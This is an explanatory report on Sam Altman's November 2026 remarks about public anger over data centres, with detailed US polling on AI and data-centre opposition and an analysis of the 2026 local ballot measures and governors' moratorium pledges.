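# Sam Altman on public anger over AI and data centres, November 2026

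## What did Sam Altman say at the Semafor conference?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 November 2026, at a conference in Menlo Park, California, he said that the way companies now build data centres "is not working for people". He also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people cures and cheaper goods in exchange for their control over the future. Thirteen days earlier, in the US midterm elections, voters had approved some 40 measures against new data centres.

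Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches early-stage startups, from 2014 to 2019. According to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*, he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab meant to build general-purpose AI for the benefit of humanity.

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Banks, shops and email services have relied on data centres for decades, but AI adds two heavier jobs: training models and running them. In training, a developer runs a vast number of calculations over text, images and other data to set the internal numbers that make a model work. A large training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Once the model is finished, chips in a data centre compute a reply piece by piece each time somebody asks ChatGPT a question, so the load grows with the number of users and the length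 of their tasks. All those chips use electricity and give off heat, so a data centre needs a big power connection and a cooling system, and people living nearby notice it.

AI companies are building so many data centres because they expect both jobs to keep growing. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman predicted OpenAI would need to spend trillions of dollars on data centres to scale ChatGPT. A year later, Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, described OpenAI adding multi-gigawatt projects across the United States. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

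### The event and the reports of it

The conference was hosted by Semafor, a news company that publishes email briefings and runs events. The media executives Justin B. Smith and Ben Smith founded it in 2022. Semafor (2026) announced "Silicon Valley & The World" as a yearly meeting between the people who build AI and the officials and financiers who shape how countries respond to it, starting with the November summit. Its technology editor, Reed Albergotti, was to lead the event with the rest of the newsroom.

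Altman spoke on Monday 16 November, although the event page, Semafor's *Silicon Valley & The World*, lists the conference dates as 17 and 18 November. An Associated Press photo caption in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026) dates his appearance to the Monday, and the technology site The Next Web had an article about the interview online by half past one that afternoon, California time.

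The event page lists Altman as a co-chair, alongside Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Ruth Porat of Google and the investor Divesh Makan. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was on the advisory board, as were the heads of several power companies. In its invitation, Semafor sorted the people it wanted into builders, regulators, funders, "context setters" (historians and political thinkers) and "cultural engines" (media and cultural figures). There was no category for people who live beside data centres. Altman was talking about these residents mostly to people who finance, supply or regulate the industry, so it makes sense to read his remarks partly as advice to his peers.

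The data-centre remarks come from a report by the news agency AFP, which Kitson (2026) reprinted for the Irish site TechCentral in *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres*. AFP did not name the interviewer, but Constantin (2026) identified Albergotti in *‘Heroes have flaws’*, a Next Web article mainly about the business half of the conversation. At the same event, Altman returned to his disputed comments on idle memory in home computers, which GamesRadar+ covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy…"* (2026).

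The AFP report opens with Altman saying that Silicon Valley's pitch to the world about AI "has missed the mark", but that phrase is AFP's paraphrase. The closest direct quotation is "terrible sales pitch", which Altman used to describe a hypothetical bargain. The headline's "public anger" is also an editor's description, and a fair one, though Altman's quoted words are milder.

AFP also made the connection to the midterms, noting the timing and asserting, without a source, that the results had forced the technology industry to rethink its public relations. Altman may well have had the votes in mind, and Albergotti may have asked about them, but there is no mention of an election in the published quotations.

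Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for optimism about the sector, estimated that 10% of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States "will not happen". In the version of the report that Kitson posted, a line under the headline gives this as "up to 10%" of construction projects. The line appears directly below Altman's name and doesn't mention Ives, so readers could easily attribute the estimate to Altman. Altman gave no figure in any of the quoted remarks.

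### Building, engagement and space

In his main concession, Altman faulted "the current way they're working, being built, and the engagement with communities", and said that this "is not working for people". The criticism covers how data centres run, how companies build them and how companies deal with the people nearby. A developer could do well on one of these and badly on another, so each has to be checked separately. Electricity bills, water use and noise are evidence on the first. The second depends on where the buildings go and what construction does to a place, and the third on what residents learned about a project, when they learned it and whether they had any say. Polls and votes can show that people are unhappy, but not, by themselves, which of the three is to blame.

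Altman had already acknowledged the public's unhappiness in August, when he said, "Clearly, people hate data centers." Osmonbekov reported at the time that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre near them and that the head of OpenAI's own data-centre work was leaving. A week after that article, *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he blamed the industry's explanations. His November wording goes further than either earlier statement because "being built" refers to conduct, rather than to public dislike or poor communication, and a company that orders data centres can change its conduct.

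Altman did not say who should change it. His next sentence was "The ecosystem will adapt". "Ecosystem" could include OpenAI, the developers that build for it, electricity utilities or county boards, and the remark as quoted does not commit any of them to anything.

He was firmer about the outcome, saying "I think data centres will get built". This forecast is hard to get wrong because it has no date or quantity. If Ives is right and 80 to 100 planned centres fall away, another 700 to 900 will go ahead and Altman will also be right. A forecast worth testing would cover how many planned centres get built, how late, and whether they end up where companies first wanted them.

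The business half of the interview, which AFP left out, helps to explain Altman's confidence. Albergotti asked about the roughly $105 billion that he said Nvidia had guaranteed for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. The question was pointed because Huang was no longer running Nvidia and his supporters were campaigning for his return. Altman answered that people "still trust their guarantees very much", and that revenue and demand for AI were growing so strongly that the industry would be fine. Asked whether the stock-market listing of Anthropic, a rival AI company, would leave too little investor money for OpenAI, he said that the past year had seen "way too much investor demand and not enough supply".

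He did admit to one kind of excess, in chipmakers' sales plans. He had reportedly warned executives at Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, of double counting, and he explained the warning in his interview with Albergotti. Many companies now make AI chips, and many of them expect to sell most of their output to the same few buyers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. To use invented figures, if OpenAI needs a million chips and three makers each plan to sell it 600,000, they plan to sell 1.8 million in total, and 800,000 chips have no buyer. Some chipmakers will therefore sell fewer chips than they expect. In Constantin's paraphrase, Altman considered the data-centre buildout itself solid.

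By Altman's account, there was plenty of capital, demand was strong and the guarantees were good. Taken with the AFP quotations, these answers leave only one of the obstacles raised in the interview, which is getting consent from the communities where data centres are built. His assurances about demand deserve some scepticism, because OpenAI intends to sell its shares to the public at some point and he has an interest in sounding confident. His admission about communities is more believable because it ran against his interest.

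Altman answered the problem of consent by pointing to the country's size. He said he had "a lot of sympathy to not wanting to have a data centre" in one's community, then added: "we have a giant country. We have a lot of space." The claim about space is literally true. If all 1,000 planned centres were built and each took 1,000 acres, which is more than most of them would need, they would cover about 1,560 square miles, less than 0.05 per cent of the country's land.

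Land is plentiful, but an AI data centre also needs a power supply on the scale of a city's, some means of cooling, fast data lines and a local government willing to approve it. Empty land often lacks the power supply. Constantin wrote in September that grid capacity holds back data centres in Europe more than public sentiment does. Even a remote centre shares roads and water with the residents of its county, and it can affect electricity customers far away. Altman's claim would be more useful if it were that there are enough places with power, water and a willing community. That can also be checked, but the size of the country is very little evidence either way.

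Altman's sympathy for towns that refuse data centres is also slightly at odds with his remark about "a lot of space". If he would understand one town's refusal, that remark amounts to a hope that some other town will accept a data centre. He did not say in the published remarks what should happen if none does.

### The "broader thing" and the sales pitch

Altman then offered a theory of why data centres attract so much hostility. He said they are "easy to point to" because they are "a big physical instantiation of this broader thing". A data centre gives people who are uneasy about AI a building to picket and a planning hearing to attend, which a language model does not.

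AFP did not quote him saying what the broader thing is. It put his remark about control straight after that, and control is probably what he meant. But news reports can rearrange interviews, so the quotations alone don't prove that he connected the two.

Altman said it is "a terrible sales pitch" if the price of a cure for cancer and cheaper products is that people "lose all agency and control and voice" in the years ahead. The part about cancer and cheaper products is AFP's paraphrase. The three nouns overlap, but "voice" is the political one, because a person might keep plenty of freedom in private life and still have no say in what AI companies build or how governments use AI.

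The sentence is conditional and can be read two ways. It could mean that the industry has described a good product badly, leaving people with the impression that they must give up control to get the cures. In that case, better explanation would help a lot. It could also mean that this really is the bargain, and no wording will make it acceptable. The phrase "sales pitch" fits the first reading better, as does Altman's complaint in September about poor communication. His criticism of how companies build fits the second, at least where data centres are concerned. He may partly hold both views.

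If Altman is right that opposition to data centres expresses a fear about AI and control, then people who distrust AI should oppose them even where they do little local harm, and cheaper electricity or a new fire station should win over few opponents. If the objections are about bills, water and noise, as people in the affected places often say, then opposition should be strongest where those problems are worst, and it should look much like opposition to any other large industrial plant. Surveys that ask people for their reasons can help to separate the two explanations, and so can comparing places where developers offered good terms with places where they did not. Polls can't show whether people will actually lose control, because that depends on the future of AI.

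## How many Americans object to AI and data centres, and what worries them?

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, and even more oppose new data centres. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community and 66% opposed building more in the United States.

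A person can hold any of the three attitudes without the others, though news reports tend to treat them as one public mood. Someone may use ChatGPT every day and still object to a noisy data centre nearby, or fear AI without caring where its data centres are built. ABC News found, for example, that only 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, while 58% opposed a data centre in their community.

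### Dislike of AI in general

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found much the same in February with different wording. There, 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly", even though respondents could say they were not sure, as 16% did. Both questions were about pace, and a person can like AI and still want it to arrive more slowly.

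In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). But people can be somewhat concerned about a threat they consider unlikely. When Ipsos asked two weeks later how high the risk of human extinction was, 33% called it high. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

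The share of Americans who see AI as bad rather than good depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. Marquette Law School found that voters called AI bad for society by 65% to 35%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Those figures add up to 100, so there was evidently no middle answer. Pew Research Center did offer one. Its *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that only 40% expected a negative effect on society over 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected equal parts of both, and most of the rest were unsure.

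Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, though the size of the gap varied. People were almost evenly split on how AI affects them personally. In the October Ipsos poll, 50% said it was good for them and 49% said it was bad.

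### Opposition to a data centre nearby

The claim that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near them, which Osmonbekov repeated in August, comes from the polling company Gallup. It telephoned 1,000 adults on 2–18 March, with a margin of error of four points, according to The Washington Times (2026). Gallup asked whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favour and 7% strongly in favour. Gallup modelled the wording on its question about nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

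The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled in the same months, February and March, and found only 49% opposed. Its question did not mention AI and let people answer "neither" (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). When Annenberg asked again in the summer, a quarter of respondents chose the neutral option (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Gallup offered no such answer, so people with mild or unformed views had to pick a side. That probably accounts for much of the 22-point gap, though the two surveys also differed in method.

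A January poll for the news site Politico shows that many people's views on data centres were not firm early in the year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% would support a data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it, which leaves about a third on neither side. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to the energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Since $5 is a small sum, some respondents may have been reacting to the idea of paying anything at all for somebody else's data centre.

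Mentioning AI seems to have little effect on voters' views about building data centres locally. The polling firm Change Research mentioned AI when describing data centres to some voters but not to others. Both groups gave almost the same answers about local building, according to the firm's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

The table lists the polls on building data centres locally by date. Embold Research, which ran the August survey for the data service Heatmap Pro, is an arm of Change Research, another pollster in the table. The March Quinnipiac figures are from Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026), and the Heatmap figures are from TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

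| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Data centre in question | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 1,330 adult citizens | in your area ("neither" allowed) | 49% |
| Gallup, from Jones | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | in your area, to support AI | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, from Texas Scorecard | March | 1,397 adults | AI data centre in their community | 65% |
| Change Research | 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters | in their local area | 65% |
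| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | in your area ("neither" allowed) | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro, from TechRadar | mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | near their community | 75% |
| Ipsos, from ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | in their community | 72% |

### Opposition to data centres anywhere

Jones described the public attitude as "not in my backyard", meaning that people accept the need for something but want it built elsewhere. Gallup had asked only about people's own areas, so its survey could not show whether local opponents would accept data centres in other places. Surveys covering both questions suggest that most would not. In October, 72% opposed building locally and 66% opposed building nationally. Change Research found a wider gap in April, when 53% opposed building nationally, 65% opposed building locally and nearly three-quarters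 opposed building on property near their own homes. Distance matters to some people, but if most local opponents simply wanted the buildings somewhere else, national opposition would be far below half.

This weakens Altman's remark that the country has "a lot of space", because building on empty land would address only objections to having a data centre nearby, not objections to data centres in general.

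Support in national polls also depends on how the question is worded. Early in the year, half of adults backed a plan to build more data centres when the question didn't mention President Trump, and fewer did when it mentioned him, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. Support can also depend on what the data centre is for. *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development*, from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, describes a poll in which people planning to vote Democratic supported data centres for online banking by 41% to 27% but opposed them for training AI models by 41% to 29%. The youngest adults were also in favour of data centres for banking and against them for AI training. Republican voters supported both uses, though they supported AI training less strongly.

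That seems to conflict with Change Research's finding that mentioning AI made little difference. The results probably differ because the think tank's poll named a single purpose, and many people assume a new data centre is for AI unless told otherwise. If so, some of the opposition is about AI even when the question doesn't mention it.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64% of respondents opposed rapid construction of data centres, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Some of them may accept slower construction, so the figure doesn't show how many people want no more data centres.

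### Who objects

Majorities in every party oppose a data centre in their community. In the October Ipsos poll, 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans did so. Republicans are divided over building data centres nationally, with 53% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement in support. The parties are closer on the speed of AI. In a poll for The Economist around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). They differ more on its risks, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious by September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

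In the later surveys, young adults were more likely than older adults to oppose data centres. Ipsos found that 80% of people under 30 opposed a local data centre, against 69% of those aged 65 or over, and Annenberg's summer figures were 70% and 57%. Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in March. Opposition may have grown faster among young people since then, or Gallup's sample may have been too small to show the difference.

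Opposition varies little by income. Gallup found no meaningful gap between richer and poorer people, and TechRadar described the opposition in the Heatmap survey as cutting across income groups. Opposition varies slightly more by place. Ipsos found 78% opposed in rural communities, 72% in suburbs and 69% in cities. Gallup found opposition highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) and lowest in the West (63%).

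Heavy users of AI are less worried about the technology than non-users, but they oppose local data centres almost as often. In an Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. A local data centre was opposed by 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heavy users, a small difference for a survey of this size, so AI companies can't rely on the popularity of their products to reduce local opposition.

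### The reasons people give

Opponents of data centres most often cited their use of resources when Gallup asked them to explain their reasons in their own words in an April web survey. Half mentioned resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Pollution came up in 16% of answers. According to The Washington Times, 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% the cost of living and 14% a generally negative view of AI. People could give several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

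Far more people cite electricity bills when the pollster mentions them. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, figures so far above Gallup's that Quinnipiac very probably read out a list. In December 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research that they were very concerned about the effect of data centres' electricity use on energy prices, 55% about the reliability of the grid and 51% about resources such as water and land. Prompted answers show that people find a worry plausible, but unprompted answers are better evidence of what was already on their minds, and bills are only one of several complaints people raise unprompted.

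In the Gallup survey, 55% of people who favoured a local data centre mentioned job opportunities, but Ipsos found that 65% of Americans said there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The supporters were thinking of work at the data centre, while Ipsos asked about jobs more broadly.

Polls about AI itself show that many Americans share the fear Altman described, of losing "agency and control". In the October Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents, including 55% of Republicans, saw a high risk that people will become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

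Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which Annenberg found more people expecting good from AI than harm, by 57% to 16%. On personal privacy and data security, 6% expected good and 69% expected harm. If the public thinks the bargain Altman imagines is a bad one, it isn't because people doubt that AI will help medicine.

### What has changed since 2024

Americans' concern about AI has barely changed in three years, according to the longest series of polls that repeats the same question. In that series, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. But in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31%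 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Attitudes to data centres changed far more. Change Research asked registered voters three times:

| Building data centres | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the US: support | 65% | 45% | about 36% |
| Across the US: oppose | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In the local area: support | 51% | 36% | 25–26% |
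| In the local area: oppose | 26% | 52% | 65% |

Opposition kept growing after April. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), 28% opposed a data centre within three miles of home in January and 50% did in October. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults in January and 10,548 in July and August about particular effects. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that the share calling data centres mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. The share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the environment from 39% to 54%.

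In Annenberg's surveys, local opposition to data centres rose 12 points between the spring and the summer. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be meaningful. This is some evidence against the idea that people oppose data centres mainly as a symbol of AI. But people who were already uneasy about AI may have only recently directed that unease at data centres, and polls of this kind can't rule that out.

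### How typical the United States is

Ipsos surveyed 32 countries about AI in 2026, and its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks the United States among the most pessimistic. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. International surveys like this one usually rely on online panels, which in poorer countries reach mainly educated city dwellers, so the real gap between Americans and people elsewhere may be smaller.

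### Strength of feeling and votes

Opposition to data centres is broad, but how much people care is less clear. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents chose "strongly oppose", but giving that answer in a telephone poll takes little effort. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that when the progressive polling group Navigator Research asked about policy priorities in September, 16% named AI, far fewer than named the cost of living. That was still more than double the share in December.

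Osmonbekov reported that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, so national polls mostly measure what people expect one to be like. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning the facts may have turned people against data centres, or those who already disliked them may have followed the news more closely.

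Questions about candidates are even weaker evidence. Politico found in October that support for building data centres had become a handicap for a candidate, after being a slight advantage in January. People answering such a question consider one issue in isolation, but when they vote they weigh it against party, prices and everything else. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, introduced the figure by claiming that opposition to data centres had "a huge impact" on the midterms. The 57% can't establish that, because many of those voters might have chosen the same candidates anyway.

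## What did voters decide about data centres in November 2026, and how much building does it stop?

Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures held on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The measures stop little construction, because each applies only in the place that voted and nine of the 40 were advisory. New state governors who promised to pause building could stop much more, but they can impose only part of a pause alone.

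AFP reported, in an article Kitson reprinted, that around 40 measures were "approved". AFP didn't name its source, but the number matches Ballotpedia's. "Approved" is wrong, though, because voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures, of which opponents won 46. Lundry's election-night tracker includes any measure whose question is about data centres, from outright bans to advisory votes (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Much of the difference from Ballotpedia's count seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums (temporary bans) and Ballotpedia three. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio and only one defeat for opponents, in Harwood, North Dakota.

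All the measures in both counts were local, a few covering a county and the rest a city, village or township. Campaigners in Ohio had also proposed a state constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts, but it needed 413,487 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Forcing a vote in the Ohio town of Wilmington took 1,122 signatures, which helps to explain why opponents have mostly fought town by town.

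### What the measures do

The table sorts Ballotpedia's 41 measures by legal type.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban (large centres only, or with narrow exceptions) | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
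| Required public vote | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantee from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favour | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
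| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
| Review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected (opponents' only loss) |

None of them set electricity rates, which are mostly a matter for state regulators.

Four of the 40 wins were in Wilmington, and all four concerned one project. In February the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Residents responded with a referendum, which lets voters veto a law that officials have already passed. Voters overturned all four rezonings with about 80% of the vote. By then the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed, so the vote was no longer needed to stop that project, but the next developer will have to ask for rezoning again.

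Ashville's vote was about a pending project. The village had agreed a summary of terms to guide its negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data-centre company that wanted to build two centres and a gas plant. Here too, about 80% voted against the terms. The result cancels them, which is a serious setback for the company, but it doesn't ban data centres in Ashville.

Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, did vote for a ban. Lundry reported 83% in favour with ballots still to count. The city had already banned data centres, and the measure makes that ban harder to undo.

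In Janesville, any development costing more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors car plant, which the city owns, now needs a public vote. Ballotpedia (2026) reported that the city council had been considering an $8 billion campus there, with 11 buildings drawing 800 megawatts. Voters could still approve the campus, but if they reject it, any new plan above the $450 million threshold will need another vote.

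Grove City set physical thresholds instead. According to Bonatesta, voters there must approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day.

### How much the margins mean

Restriction won most of the votes by a wide margin. Lundry put the median vote for restriction at 77%, and its share of all votes cast at 73%. The advisory questions drew the largest majorities, averaging 81%, while Maine's moratoriums averaged 74%. Support for restriction was also higher where the ballot text included the words "data center", averaging 76% against 64% where it didn't.

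Harwood's measure was one of those that didn't mention data centres. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. They may not have realised it was about data centres, or they may have disliked a rule that would also have applied to other industries.

The tendency of unsure voters to vote no on a measure can't explain the results. It would have helped opponents wherever a yes meant allowing a data centre, but they also won nearly every contest in which they needed a yes.

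However, the places that voted are a poor sample of the country. Many held a vote because residents had already organised against a data centre and collected signatures. Lundry's 47 measures drew roughly 260,000 votes in total, in a country where more than 100 million people usually vote in a midterm. The 73% is close to the 72% of adults who opposed a local data centre in October's Ipsos poll, and the two together are better evidence than either alone. The ballots also show that people will turn out and vote this way when the result has legal force, which a poll can't show.

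A local ban also cannot stop a data centre outside the area it covers. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, in the neighbouring state of Minnesota.

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) listed several councils that had restricted data centres without a public vote and before any developer applied. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium lasting through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

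### The governors who promised a pause

Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the governorship of Texas from the Republican Greg Abbott after promising an "immediate moratorium on data centers" that would last until the state legislature passed what she called "real protections". According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), she wants those laws to require skilled union labour and to stop companies using non-disclosure agreements, which forbid local officials and others who sign them from revealing a project's details.

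Hinojosa's case was partly about resources and partly about control. "The people have no say," she said of data centres in Texas. "They have no power." Two weeks after the election, Altman talked about a similar loss of "agency and control and voice", though he was talking about the future rather than planning decisions.

After the election, Quasim (2026) reported in *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion* that the pledge stood. Hinojosa has also made clear that she doesn't want to stop construction for good and wants to make it fairer to companies and the public, according to *“蓝潮”拖累AI基建扩张速度* (2026) by 财联社 (Cailian Press), a Chinese financial news service.

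Abbott had already used his power as governor in the summer to order a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. Hinojosa could presumably issue a similar order, which would seriously hinder any project that needs a new connection. Requiring union labour or restricting NDAs would take a law. Bonatesta lists the Texas House, but not the Senate, among the Democrats' wins, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes to pass one. The legislature normally meets for up to 140 days from January in odd-numbered years, so a freeze that lasts until it acts could end within months, or last much longer if the two parties can't agree.

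The limits are similar in Ohio. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), a newsletter round-up, cites a Bloomberg report that the incoming governor, Amy Acton, can halt state permits by executive order. But Acton needs the legislature to extend the state's freeze on tax credits for data centres.

Texas and Ohio are the clearest examples of states whose new governors campaigned on stopping or pausing construction. Rike and Buchanan also list Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico. The governors of New York and Oregon promised to extend existing moratoriums. Other winners made narrower promises. The incoming governors of Iowa and Nevada want to end tax breaks, and Florida's Byron Donalds, a Republican, wants data centres to supply their own power.

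About 40% of pending US capacity is in states where new governors made these promises, according to the market intelligence firm Cleanview. The investment bank Evercore puts the share in Texas, Ohio and Georgia alone at more than 40%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. *中期选举后美数据中心恐遭叫停* (2026), from the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网), reports that Goldman Sachs thinks state moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned capacity. These figures are upper limits on what the new governors could delay, because a pause on new approvals would not affect projects that are already approved, and a governor who wants better terms will let some of the others through.

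### Did the issue decide any race?

Nobody has shown that data centres changed how people voted. The best evidence is an NBC exit poll, cited by Rike and Buchanan, in which 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on answers of this kind, which don't show whether people would have voted differently without the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community. Many of those voters must have backed the losing side, since most Republicans oppose data centres too.

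NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the poll for release by Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the finding. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only which party voters preferred on data centres, and they may have preferred the same party on most issues that year.

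PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres. Those platforms also covered many other issues, and Democrats did very well almost everywhere. Bonatesta reported that they made a net gain of 262 state legislative seats, adding members in 54 chambers across 33 states. A swing that wide would probably have carried some of these governors in whatever they had said about data centres. In Texas, Abbott had himself paused grid connections, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the industry.

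A better test would compare the swing in places that had a disputed project with the swing in similar places that didn't. Before the election, Data Center Watch saw only "limited evidence" that the issue consistently determines results. That still seems right, though the issue may well have decided a close race somewhere.

Lundry, who drew on three Election Day surveys and 145 polls from the year, thinks the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. Altman similarly called data centres a "physical instantiation" of something broader, but he probably meant control over the future rather than household bills.

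### Projects blocked or delayed before the vote

Local opposition was holding up data centres long before November. The most quoted figure, 75 projects worth about $130 billion, covers January to March 2026 and comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns, petitions and government decisions across the United States.

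The figure combines projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch doesn't publish the split in its free summary, and it sells the project-level data, so cancellations could make up most of the 75 projects or only a handful. Some headlines mention only blocked projects, such as *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026), although the article's text reads "blocked or delayed". A $1 billion project adds the same amount to the total whether it is cancelled or opens six months late, even though the developer's losses would be very different.

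The first quarter was also unusually bad for developers. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts the tracker's total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 the figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those projects were still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

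The number of opposition groups also levelled off. Fortune (2026) reported that it rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March, but it had reached only 843 by the summer. Every state except Hawaii had at least one group. Their strength varies widely, and one petition in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, over a third of the signatures Data Center Watch counted on Change.org that quarter.

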